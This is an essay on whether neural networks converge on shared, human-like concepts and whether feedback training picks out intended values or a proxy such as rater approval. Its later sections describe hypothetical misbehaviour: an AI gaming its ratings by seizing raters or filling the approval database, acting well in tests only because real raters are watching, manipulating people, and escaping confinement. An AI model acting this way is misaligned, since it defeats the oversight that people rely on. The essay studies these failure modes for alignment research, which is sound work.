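A more damaging result is that the score depends on the size of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 may not be very near. A vision model and a language model may both match one car with another because the collection contains few cars. With millions of items, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million items,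 the score for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

That is still far above the score expected by chance, which also falls as the collection grows. But pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the test isn't impossibly hard. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection instead of a fixed ten, agreement between vision and language models was stable at every size. Vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

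They also tested 55 language models to see whether better ones keep moving closer to vision models. Among newer models, the trend partly continued when ability was measured by text prediction or everyday common sense, but it levelled off when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. They did not update the vision models, and an old vision model could itself have limited the agreement, although the plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

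*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions between concepts in different models, rather than the concepts' positions. Two maps can give a station different coordinates and still show the same direction from it to the museum. The team tested 25 vision models and 19 language models on categories such as "dog" and "cat", using the average over each category's members as its position. They rotated one model's space to fit another's, then compared the direction from one category to another in the two models. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. Untrained networks scored near zero.

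This is good evidence that models relate familiar categories to each other in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that they would have come up with those categories on their own, because the researchers took them from an existing human list.

### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks' representations have the same structure, it should be possible to align them without knowing which points correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector for use in search engines. Its method, vec2vec, takes one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages. It uses neither the text nor any matched pairs of vectors.

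The method trains a translator to meet several requirements at once. Translated vectors must be indistinguishable from genuine ones to a second network trained to tell them apart. A vector translated into the other space and back must return to where it started. Passages whose vectors were similar before translation must still have similar vectors afterwards.

To test the translator, Jha and colleagues translated a new passage's vector and checked whether the closest of 8,192 genuine vectors in the target model's space belonged to the same passage. Across 20 combinations of source and target model, it did between 82% and 100% of the time. The rate was 99% for Granite and GTR, which descend from different base models, and zero for the same pair without translation. Cosine similarity alone would be weaker evidence, because a rival method scored 0.85 when translating from Granite to a model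 called GTE, close to vec2vec's 0.87, but matched almost no passages correctly.

The translators were much less reliable outside the material they had trained on. They still worked well on most tweets, but on medical records the success rate for models with different base models ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to or from CLIP, which had trained on images as well as text, the success rate ranged from almost zero to 72%. Three of the five text models also shared a base model, and the pairings among them hardly needed translating. The harder cases are still the best evidence that text models converge, because a method without a dictionary can use only the shape of the data. But both sets of passages came from one collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, which would also make their shapes more similar.

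The similarity of two networks' representations doesn't reliably show whether they think or behave alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that models could agree in their representations while disagreeing in their reasoning. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small image classifiers that learned the same tasks in different orders. In one version, they reached almost identical accuracy, about 98.7%, but their internal representations stayed measurably different. In the main experiment, longer training didn't remove the difference. These are toy networks, and broad training may leave less room for such differences, but the results show that matching behaviour doesn't establish matching concepts.

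### Readable features and the problem of selection

Similarity scores can show that two networks arrange items alike, but they don't identify the concepts either network uses. To find those concepts, researchers have to look inside a network. Single neurons are a poor guide because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a vision model responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is that a network has to store more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons and the features overlap.

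A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that tries to undo this overlap. It takes the activations x of one layer, rewrites them as a much longer list of features f, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises strong or numerous features, so nearly all of f is zero on any input. Researchers then collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature after what those inputs have in common.

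In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Other features responded to security flaws in code or to flattery. A large model evidently has internal directions that match some human concepts well, including fairly abstract ones.

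It is much harder to say how many of its concepts are like this. Researchers notice and publish the features they can understand, and a feature that tracked a regularity no human has a word for would look like noise. In the largest Claude dictionary, roughly two thirds of the features never became active in a large sample of text. Even a feature with a clear name may respond to other things when it is only weakly active. To avoid hand-picking, some teams have a language model describe all the features, then test how well each description predicts where its feature becomes active. But these English descriptions can only succeed for features that English describes well.

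The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on the autoencoder itself. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, with different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their features. If the model had one fixed list of concepts and the method simply read it out, the overlap should be much higher. The individual features can still be real, but this is a reason not to treat an autoencoder's output as an inventory of the model's concepts.

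### Where networks and people disagree

Direct comparisons of networks with people give mixed results. Huh and colleagues found that colours have roughly the same layout in human perception, in a language model's representations and in a map built from which colours occur together in images. However, colour is an unusually simple domain.

Researchers have also compared networks' representations with brain recordings and found some similarities. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the extent of the match controversial. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) points out that very different vision models get similar scores on the usual measures of similarity to the brain, so these measures may be unable to tell a brain-like model from one that isn't.

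*Adversarial examples* are the clearest mismatch between networks' concepts and ours. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photo that a network had correctly classified as a panda and changed every pixel by an amount too small to see. The network then classified the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence, though any person would still see a panda. The network told the two animals apart as we do on ordinary photographs, but not on images almost identical to them.

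Altered images of this kind often fool other networks too. To explain this, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in 2019. They altered images so that a network assigned them to the wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. Every label looked wrong to a human, yet the new network did far better than chance on normal photographs. The invisible patterns were therefore real regularities that networks, but not people, use to predict what a photograph shows. This supports the claim that networks converge with one another, but counts against the claim that they converge on human concepts.

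Networks can also weigh visible features differently than people do. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and a standard image classifier on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People went by shape about 96% of the time, while the classifier did so about 22% of the time and otherwise went by texture. In 2023, a much larger vision model from Google went by shape 87% of the time, so this particular mismatch may shrink as models grow.

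Philosophers would call the panda case a *disjunction problem*. If an internal state responds to pandas and also to some doctored gibbons, it is unclear whether it represents "pandas" or "pandas or doctored gibbons". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the statistical measures behind the Platonic hypothesis can't settle this. Two networks can match perfectly on a set of normal photographs and still represent different things, because the difference only shows up on inputs outside the set.

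### Shared data or a shared world

Networks do agree, but only partly, and they agree most among networks trained on the same kind of data and on broad categories. Whether this agreement supports the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on its cause. Today's networks learn from text that people wrote and photographs that people chose to take, usually of medium-sized objects in human surroundings. The networks could agree because they have all absorbed the same human way of dividing up the world, even if other ways would work equally well.

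Edge detectors are the best counterexample to the view that networks converge only because they train on similar collections of photos. They appear in many vision networks and in the visual systems of animals, which don't learn from such collections. But edge detectors are close to what an engineer would derive as an efficient way to encode images. That makes them a special case, so their recurrence is weak evidence about whether a learner must also form concepts such as "tree" or "window".

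A defender can say that the hypothesis only predicts convergence for systems with broad experience, so a network should also learn from data such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. A sceptic can answer that people designed the instruments that collect this data and decided where to point them. That answer seems too strong if it rules out all evidence gathered with human instruments. A thermometer, for example, measures temperature, which existed before people invented thermometers. The narrower worry that people mostly record what already fits their concepts is harder to dismiss.

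An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the data and the world independently. Researchers would train similar networks on recordings of the same environments from very different sensors, such as cameras, sonar and radar, with no captions and no human choice of what to record. They would train others on data from the same kinds of sensors in simulated environments with a different underlying structure. If the world's structure drives convergence, networks that share a world should form matching concepts despite having different sensors. If the data drive it, agreement should depend on the sensors and on how the material was selected. The researchers would compare the networks' concepts with people's only at the end. Ideally, they would also test directly for natural latents, since a high similarity score doesn't show that a variable meets either of the two conditions.

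No study appears to have separated the effect of the training data from the effect of the part of the world it shows, at scale and with natural data. The closest attempt, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), compared human brains with three vision models of the same architecture. Each model was trained from scratch on 10 million images of either human surroundings, cells or the Earth from satellites. The type of image was one of several factors that affected how well the models matched the brains. But cells and cities are different parts of the world as well as different data, so the comparison can't isolate either effect.

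Smaller experiments allow more control over training conditions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that several models trained to predict the same environment developed compatible representations. For some pairs, a simple mapping between the two models preserved their ability to plan, though architecture limited how far this went. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) used an artificial world that was kept separate from the process that generated the training data. Models trained on entirely different sets of tasks in that world still developed aligned representations. The hypothesis predicts this result, and training on human text can't explain it. However, the researchers designed their world with a compact structure, and the dispute is over whether the physical world has one at the level of everyday concepts.

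## Whether human values are among the shared concepts

Comparisons between neural networks mostly use categories such as dogs, cats and cars. Alignment depends on concepts such as what a person wants, what counts as harming someone, and whether an AI is accepting correction. An AI could share all our concepts of animals and objects and still have none that correspond to these. Yudkowsky expects something like this, while Wentworth mostly doesn't.

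### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In his comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky ranked human concepts by how likely an AI is to share them. He thinks an AI is most likely to share concepts that only serve to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in one. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, such as seeing a chair as something to sit on. One reader added that an AI's sensors and means of acting will be quite different from ours. Yudkowsky expects the least agreement on *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings as well as on the environment.

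Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". How easy a proof or a textbook is depends on how much effort a human brain needs to follow it, though people tend to treat easiness as a property of the proof or textbook itself. An AI might have nothing that resembles effort. Yudkowsky suggested that it might instead sort things by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, or into those it can predict and those it can't. Neither scheme contains our category. He allowed that "easy to understand" may be general enough for the AI to have a matching concept, so even his leading example is tentative.

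Readers of the thread offered "appealing" as another reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that aren't reflective. Marriage is debatable, because after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say two people were never married while their neighbours say they were. Concepts can evidently depend on the thinker to different degrees, which fits Yudkowsky's gradient better than a sharp division.

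Yudkowsky counts both human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective. A commenter argued that values are reflective because much of what people want for its own sake concerns their own experience, such as being happy or free of pain, and because people also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, the goal of a robot that only minimises the amount of blue in the universe involves the robot itself only if part of it is blue. Yudkowsky didn't explain why corrigibility is reflective, but a possible reason is that an AI that accepts correction has to distinguish informing its overseers from manipulating them, and minds that work differently might make that distinction differently.

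Humans also differ from each other internally, so one reader asked whether two random people should misunderstand each other in the same way. Another answered that human brains share an architecture, so people's reflective concepts rarely differ much, whereas an AI might think about power consumption or computing time where a person thinks about willpower. The first reader asked how much difference would be too much, and got no clear answer.

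The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* orders concepts differently. It predicts that advanced AI will keep roughly human concepts for things that people perceive, such as dogs, chairs and other people, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features humans already use. It considers alien concepts much more likely in fundamental physics, where humans keep replacing old concepts with more useful ones. Our physics is very different from that of the ancient Greeks, but our idea of a dog is much the same. "Electron" is therefore one of the concepts that the essay considers an AI more likely to discard. Yudkowsky's ordering depends on how far a concept involves the thinker, while the essay's depends on whether a better concept is available. Both could be partly right, though neither is based on measurements.

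The essay also describes concepts that people invent for a particular purpose, such as the pawn in chess. Someone who never plays chess but has to predict the players' moves will soon need the concept of a pawn. Much of the case for expecting an AI to have a concept of human values is similar. The AI would need the concept to predict what people do, even if values are like pawns and the AI doesn't share human purposes.

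### Yudkowsky's broader claim of 2022

Yudkowsky drew no such distinctions of degree in item 33 of his 2022 list. He wrote that the contents of GPT-3, an early large language model, were very likely "incredibly alien", with nothing that would translate well into human thinking even if people could see it.

One commenter found the difference between the two statements stark, but wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had changed his mind. Both the list of rants and a quick reply in conversation may state his view imprecisely. The commenter would also have expected Yudkowsky to signal a real change with a phrase like "I now think", which he didn't. There is also some evidence that the milder view is old. A former MIRI researcher recalled thinking that matching an AI's ontology to ours was hard and absolutely critical, while Yudkowsky seemed more optimistic. Yudkowsky thought people would probably solve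 the problem while making AI more capable, because an idea such as carbon atoms in a diamond is stable.

Other readers thought item 33 was mainly about how an AI thinks. They divided a mind into its model of the world and everything else, such as planning, goals and habits. The model might contain recognisable concepts of "human" and "diamond" while the rest was so unfamiliar that nobody could tell whether the AI was making plans about humans or doing something else with the concept. If that is what Yudkowsky meant, his argument could hold even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. This reading is plausible but doesn't fully fit item 33, because Yudkowsky also denies there that an AI's thoughts are "built up from the same concepts you use".

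### Values as a property of people

Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that human values could be a natural concept. He expected readers to object that they are too arbitrary, being a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. But a tree's biology is a jumble too, and "tree" is still a good concept because it summarises what one tree can tell us about other trees far away. "Human" summarises people in the same way. The haphazard origin of human values is therefore no reason to expect other minds to lack the concept.

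Wentworth compared human values to a tree's branching pattern, because values are a property of people rather than things in their own right. The information in the concept "tree" divides roughly into components, one of which is how the tree branches, and he expects the information in "human" to divide similarly, with values as one component. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, end up with a *simple embedding* of human values. He used "embedding" to mean whatever picks out a concept within a model, and called it simple if, for example, one neuron or one direction among the activations tracks the concept. Neural networks of various designs have simple embeddings of trees.

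He was most doubtful about the step from things to their properties, and this does seem to be the weak point. Anyone can see how a tree branches, but an observer has to infer people's values from what they do and say, which also depends on what they believe and how well they reason. A woman carrying an umbrella may expect rain, or she may just like the umbrella. The information about a person may not separate cleanly into wants, beliefs and reasoning ability.

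In a later comment, Wentworth said his 70% had covered only the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He had since raised that estimate to at least 85%. He was less certain whether values themselves are natural abstractions. Liberty, for instance, may be a natural concept and an input to many people's values, even though people disagree about why it matters and how much of it to give up for other things. An AI could have concepts of liberty, pain and friendship without having any single concept of how people weigh them against each other. Builders who want an AI to pursue "what people value" need those weights too.

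Arguments from cultural variation are the main reason Wentworth doubts that human values are natural abstractions. People who share a culture can often infer each other's values, but values may differ widely between cultures. To be a natural latent, a summary of human values would have to be recoverable from any large enough group of people, so it could not include anything the groups disagree about.

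The other person in that discussion replied that disagreement requires shared concepts. Two cultures can argue about how far liberty should give way to order only if both have some idea of liberty and order. This is a fair argument for shared inputs, but it doesn't show that values are shared. The same person admitted that European imperialism has influenced every culture and that all humans have similar minds. Agreement between cultures is therefore only weak evidence about what a very different mind would conclude.

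### What it takes to predict people

Another commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* accepted that human values depend on what goes on inside humans, but pointed out that human behaviour does too. An AI that deals with people has to predict that behaviour. It can do so with little computation by treating people as if they were pursuing goals, so an efficient model should represent those goals fairly explicitly. The commenter was less confident that an AI would also represent what people would come to value if they thought about it more. But people do find this idea useful, for instance when they guess what a younger cousin will care about as they grow up.

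When Wentworth returned to Yudkowsky's example a year and a half later, he gave a similar answer. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans, though he wasn't confident. He thought it was obvious that an AI wouldn't use the concept internally the way a human does. A person judges whether an explanation is easy partly by noticing how hard it was to follow, whereas an AI could only rely on its model of people. The two men may therefore disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky was describing the concepts an AI uses in its own thinking, while Wentworth was describing the ones it uses to think about us, and a goal could refer to either kind.

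Some of the abilities that make an AI dangerous also require concepts of this kind. An AI that is good at manipulating people, for example, must know something about what they understand and want. One reader remarked that an AI with no idea what people find easy to understand might be bad at talking its way out of confinement, because its arguments would be too complex for anyone to follow.

An AI can understand how people think without thinking that way itself. The commenter who rejected natural abstraction described a four-year-old who divides the world into Good people and Evil people and wants to fix the government by replacing the Evil ones. An adult can understand this idea and still think it has nothing to do with how governments work. A much more capable AI might see our values the same way.

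People also often act against the values they profess. A man may sincerely say that his family comes first and then spend every weekend at the office. Economists call the preferences implied by people's choices *revealed preferences*, and one critic argued that the gap between these and professed values makes "value alignment" incoherent. The commenter with the cousin replied that a good predictor would need both concepts, because people use their professed values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do. It would even help to know what a person would value if they were more consistent and thought harder, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict the mistakes students will make.

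The critic agreed that a superintelligent AI would understand all this, but argued that neither what people think they want nor what they would endorse after reflection is coherent enough to apply in circumstances very different from ours. The comparison with mathematics doesn't resolve this objection, because a maths problem has a set of valid answers whatever the students think, and it is unclear whether a person's half-formed values have one. An AI that needs to predict people has reason to form several concepts that could reasonably be called "human values", but that need doesn't determine which of them the builders meant.

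Another participant argued that no amount of predictive skill could decide it. A thermostat behaves as if it wants its sensor to be at a certain temperature, but it would behave in the same way if it wanted the whole room to be at that temperature, or the whole world. A superintelligent AI would face the same problem with us. A person who drives to work every day may want above all to survive and be bad at judging risk, or may judge the risk quite well and care about other things too. Any explanation of behaviour combines a goal with an account of how well someone pursues it, and more than one combination will fit. In an extreme case, let R(a) be how much a person values the result of action a. Then

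argmax R(a) = argmin [−R(a)]

so someone who always does what is best according to R behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite values and always makes the worst possible choice.

An opponent replied that humans, unlike thermostats, have goals that some imagined situations would satisfy and others wouldn't, and that evidence about evolution and the brain can help identify those goals. The opponent added that if there were no fact about what people want, there would be no fact about whether an AI was aligned with them, so the alignment problem would disappear. The first participant answered that evidence about evolution helps only someone who has already decided what some evolved creatures want.

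The opponent's reply seems good enough to rule out the person with reversed values, since nobody would seriously describe a human that way. It helps less with the driver, because both interpretations are reasonable and an AI that wanted to help would discourage the trip under only one of them.

### When no human is there to predict

The imaginary AI that models everything as quantum fields can predict people perfectly without thinking in any of their concepts. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth had already discussed a similar case, a model that simulates every molecule in some humans. Their values are in the model, since it correctly predicts everything those values affect. But using the values as a target would still require specifying where they are among all those molecules. He concluded that specifying this is the hard part and that predictive power alone isn't enough to do it.

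The participants in the 2024 thread considered how training the quantum-field AI to imitate a philosopher's moral judgements could go wrong. Suppose she answers each question aloud, someone types up her answer, and the developers reward the AI if its output matches. The AI could get full marks by working out what she believes, by predicting the sound waves in a certain part of the room, or by predicting the state of the computer memory that will hold the typed answer. Since the AI represents everything as fields, it has no obvious reason to prefer the first method.

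All three methods give the same answers during training. But once the philosopher goes home, the air in the room and the contents of the memory no longer have anything to do with moral philosophy, so an AI that had learned to predict either of them would produce nonsense. The commenter who made this argument doubted that a human would recognise whatever the AI went on to maximise as doing right by the philosopher.

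When the philosopher was judging the AI's answers, "what the philosopher would accept" referred to a judgment she was about to make. Once the AI is working alone, the phrase refers to what she would say if asked, and nobody will ask her. Developers then have no right answer that would expose a wrong one. Their usual check, testing a model on examples kept out of training, doesn't reproduce this situation because someone supplied the right answers to those examples too.

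One participant replied that the AI could simulate the philosopher and see what she says. The AI can certainly do this, but it might have learned a different method. Someone would also have to decide how to word the question, what the simulated philosopher knows and how long she may think, and her answer could depend on all of these. Courts have a mild version of this problem when they ask what the legislators who passed an old law would have said about the internet.

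The problem gets worse as the AI becomes more capable. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI will probably have options that no human could have imagined and that fit awkwardly at best into human concepts. He admits that he can't give a direct example, since he is human. If he is right, the simulated philosopher would have to judge such an option from a description in human terms, and her answer might depend on which description she was given. Her real counterpart would have the same difficulty, so a perfect translation between the two ontologies wouldn't remove it.

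A participant with a background in machine learning thought that the trouble came from "accidental omniscience" rather than alien concepts. Normal training gives a model little reason to learn, say, which server stores a document. A model that had learned this would do badly on documents written after its training, and its developers would have a strong financial incentive to fix it. The commenter who had raised the problem replied that it doesn't require omniscience, because a less knowledgeable model could rely on other accidental features of its training data. The point about incentives seems right for failures that people can see, but it doesn't cover the situations that worried the commenter, in which nobody knows the right answer.

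The same participant also expected any model trained on a lot of English to develop a reliable translation between its own concepts and English. A preference for simple solutions should then push the model's concepts towards an English speaker's. This is a strong reply for current models, which first learn from human text. Someone else compared people to a five-year-old who can ask an adult for something heavy without knowing how the adult defines the word. Perhaps we could likewise tell an AI to use words as we do. Another reader agreed that this may work for a while, but only if the adult means well.

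Another reader pointed out that an AI with a completely untranslatable ontology couldn't learn anything from our books, including those on physics. It would have to rediscover science through its own experiments, which might take decades. In the meantime it would be bad at manipulating people, and they could unplug it. The quantum-field AI avoids this only because it has enough computing power to simulate the world directly. Real systems have nothing like that much computing power, which is one reason Wentworth expects them to use natural abstractions.

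The commenter who devised the philosopher example conceded that a more realistic model could learn to represent the philosopher's actual beliefs instead of the physical signals that go with them. But the model could still learn the signals instead, and it would earn just as much reward.

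## Why feedback may pick out a proxy instead of the intended concept

In the philosopher example, the typed answers always matched her beliefs, but real feedback contains mistakes. If a rater approves a confident but wrong answer, a model that aims for the rater's approval gains reward on that question, while a model that aims for correct answers loses it. Training on imperfect ratings can therefore favour the wrong target even if the model already holds the right concept. Training may also fail when every rating is correct, but mistaken ratings make the argument more direct because they reward the model for pursuing something else.

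### Alignment by default and its window

*Alignment by default* is the possibility that ordinary training produces an aligned AI because the model has already learned the right concept and adopts it as its goal. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth imagined two stages of training. The model first learns to predict unlabeled data, as in pretraining, and ends up with a simple embedding of human values. Developers then collect data on what people want and train the model further on it.

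However developers gather the data, the data are only a proxy for human values. Wentworth suggested that bad data might help. Suppose the data are so noisy that human values fit them about as well as a precise account of how the developers collected them. The model already has an embedding of human values, so using it is an easy way to score well. If the noise hides any advantage of the precise account, training won't favor moving away from the embedding. The model then uses human values as "a proxy for our proxy of human values".

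This works only if the data are good enough for training to settle on human values but too poor for it to pick up the details of how people produced the labels. Wentworth warned that there may be no data quality that meets both conditions. He also thought most of the objectives people use would fail, because they are so far from human values that training would pick up the difference from even a little data. Developers could try many objectives and keep the AIs that seem to behave well, but this selects for AIs that look good to developers, which is another proxy, and the procedure has no way to detect deception. Wentworth expected this to be the main way the path would fail.

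He put the chance of success at 10 to 20% if the embedding exists. Multiplying that by his 70% for the embedding gives 7 to 14%, which fits his overall figure of about 10% in the short term. He guessed perhaps half that in the long term. These figures are one person's judgements from 2020 and aren't based on data. He still considered the path worth attention because a success would be unusually good. An AI that pursued a basically correct model of human values could help design its successors without making alignment errors worse each time. However, nobody could be sure that the approach had worked.

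Vanessa Kosoy, one of two other alignment researchers who reviewed the argument, thought that learning theory supports its core, whatever kind of AI is involved. Labels are scarce and observations are plentiful. A learner needs far fewer labels if they are simple to express in concepts it has already learned from observations. It still needs some labels and an assumption about how they relate to human values.

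Steven Byrnes compared learning a concept from feedback to seeing a stranger who shares no language with you point at two power outlets. You would assume the stranger means "power outlets", not "places to keep a screwdriver away from", but he doubted that human values stand out in this way. He said that he wouldn't recognise the values of an ideal philosopher after long reflection even if he saw ten examples, and that "human values" in the everyday sense are full of contradictions. He thought the 10% estimate was much too high.

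### Two targets that fit the ratings

Wentworth discussed the problem again with Eli Tyre in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). In item 20 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best explanation of their ratings will include those errors. Tyre didn't see why a reward that was slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic.

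Tyre imagined giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics and camping trips. Wentworth expected the AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness, which it could do without labels. But he expected heavy training on ratings to make the AI pursue its concept of the rating process instead, because doing so earns more reward wherever the two concepts differ.

He thinks a reward that is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm, but ratings are dangerous because they can be roughly right in some situations and very wrong in others. As a mild everyday example, someone who spends 95% of a day at a theme park in queues may find that the queues make up only about 30% of their memory of it. One reader added that most people, if surveyed, will say there is no limit to what should be spent to save a child from leukaemia, though no health service could act on that answer.

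Another reader pointed out that optimising a flawed proxy doesn't always give bad results. Let the proxy be U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. Choosing the options with the highest U selects for both high V and high X. If extreme values of V are more common than extreme errors, V can keep rising as the selection gets stricter. The reader had proved theorems about this with Drake Thomas, mainly for errors that are independent of true value. A third reader objected that real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a proxy can match true value in familiar cases and be almost unrelated to it elsewhere.

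An AI with the rating process as its goal would act differently depending on how its concept of that process extends beyond training. Wentworth gave three examples. The AI might arrange the world to look good in the snapshots that a hypothetical rater would see. It might lock the actual raters into suits that press the approval button for them. Or it might fill the database of ratings with approvals.

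Tyre replied that developers would penalise such acts in simulated tests. Wentworth answered that an AI with an accurate model of its training would work out that real people are rating the simulation. It would then avoid seizing the simulated raters because the real ones would mark it down. Outside the simulation, the same goal would favour seizing the real raters. The AI wouldn't have to plan ahead or set out to deceive anyone. But this argument assumes that the AI explicitly represents the rating process and makes plans around it, and Tyre doubted that GPT-4 worked like that. He guessed that it was closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb.

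Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the same choice for an AI that answers questions. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), he imagined training it on questions that people can answer reliably. It might learn the *intended policy* of honestly reporting what it knows, or the *instrumental policy* of saying whatever gets a good score, for instance by predicting what a human would answer. The two policies diverge on questions that a human couldn't have answered. ARC's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with a diamond on a pedestal. If the diamond is gone but the camera picture looks normal, an AI that simulates a human observer reports that the diamond is there, while one that reports what it knows says that it's gone.

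### How many mistakes it takes

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows when the rating process becomes the better explanation of the labels. It uses the principle of *minimum description length*, which favours the explanation that allows the shortest complete record of the data:

total bits = bits to name the target + bits to record the labels, given the target

Suppose each label is a yes or a no, and the model already represents both the intended concept and the raters. Specifying the rating process takes 190 more bits than specifying the intended concept, because the description has to cover who the raters are, what they see and where they go wrong. The raters mislabel 2% of cases, and an accurate model of them predicts every mistake.

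A model that uses the intended concept has to treat the mistakes as noise. The best it can do is give 98% probability to its own answer. A label then costs 0.029 bits when the rater is right and 5.64 bits when the rater is wrong. With an error rate of e, the average cost is

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

which is 0.141 bits per label for e = 0.02. A model that uses the rating process predicts every label, so it pays only the extra 190 bits at the start. After N labels, it has the shorter record if

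0.141 × N > 190

and this is true from about 1,340 labels onwards.

If the raters make mistakes in only 0.1% of cases, the mistakes add only 0.0114 bits per label and the crossover comes at about 16,700 labels. Making errors twenty times rarer therefore allows only about twelve times as many labels before the crossover, and developers can easily collect more than 16,700.

If the errors are truly random instead, neither model can predict them, so both need 0.141 bits per label to encode them, and the intended concept stays 190 bits ahead however many labels there are. Image classifiers behave similarly. They can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty wrong labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one.

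Many real mistakes will fall in between. Suppose that all the errors occur in one tenth of the questions, where raters are wrong 20% of the time, and that nobody can predict the errors more precisely than that. A model of the raters then still uses 0.072 bits per label, so it gains only 0.069 bits per label and needs about 2,740 labels to catch up.

Wentworth's window has a rough equivalent here. If the model has a million candidate concepts, picking one out takes about 20 bits of information. A label with a 2% error rate supplies at most 0.86 bits, so training needs at least two dozen labels to find the intended concept. The window would then start at a few dozen labels, or probably rather more, and end at 1,340.

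The calculation assumes that learning favours short descriptions, which is only partly true of gradient descent. Training does reduce the number of bits needed to encode each label, because that number is the loss measured in bits. But no term in the loss penalises the extra 190 bits. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks with randomly chosen parameters compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones, which gives training some tendency towards simple solutions. Fine-tuning also tends to find solutions close to the parameters it starts from, but neither tendency is equivalent to minimising description length.

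It is unclear whether the intended concept or the rating process is simpler to specify. Christiano pointed out that an AI that already predicts people can reuse the same machinery to predict their ratings, but may need new machinery to translate its knowledge into honest answers. In that case, training would favor the rating process from the first label, and even perfect ratings wouldn't make it favor the intended concept.

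A preference for simplicity also can't identify the mistakes by itself. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations ranks badly wrong accounts of people's goals and competence as high as the true one. Someone has to add an assumption about which of the raters' choices count as errors.

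### What people call a tree

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, argued in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) that even the concept "tree" has two possible targets, what people judge to be a tree and what actually is one. These differ because a good enough fake will fool people. A network that learns from human text needs to model how people make this judgment, including their mistakes, because people who take a fake tree for a real one will talk about it as a tree. The network has much less reason to learn what is *actually* a tree.

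Gao tried to define "actually a tree" as the concept people would reach if they kept refining their understanding, for instance by studying biology. He admitted that this process might never settle, or might settle on something odd, so the concept may not be well defined. Even if it is well defined, it is less useful for predicting people than the procedure they actually use.

If he is right, finding a human concept inside a language model and making it the AI's goal would not solve the problem of mistaken ratings. An AI that wanted as many things as possible that people judge to be trees could meet that goal with fakes. Asking for real trees in plain English doesn't help, because the AI still has to work out what the request refers to.

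A commenter expected future models to learn the connection between human words and real things by acting in an environment while a person rewards them. Gao answered that this person could be fooled too, for example if the AI cut down a tree and left a papier-mâché one in its place.

The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests a better reply. An AI that predicts the physical world, as well as what people say about it, needs to know that real trees grow and drop seeds while papier-mâché ones go soft in the rain. If "tree" is a natural latent, the AI's best model of the world should contain it, whatever raters believe. Gao said that a sizeable part of his remaining optimism rests on a possibility like this. However, he expects an AI's concepts to move further from ours as it becomes more capable, which would make the connection between them harder to learn when it matters most.

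Gao also questioned the intuition that the truth must be simpler to specify than people's beliefs about it. Collin Burns had argued that a list of correct answers to very hard questions, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would be enough to distinguish what is true from what humans think is true. The list could be fairly short, so in one sense the truth is simple. Gao replied that working out what a short description specifies can take an enormous amount of computation. A few lines can state a hard mathematical problem and determine its answer, but finding that answer may take centuries. A concept with a short description could therefore still be very complicated for a neural network to represent.

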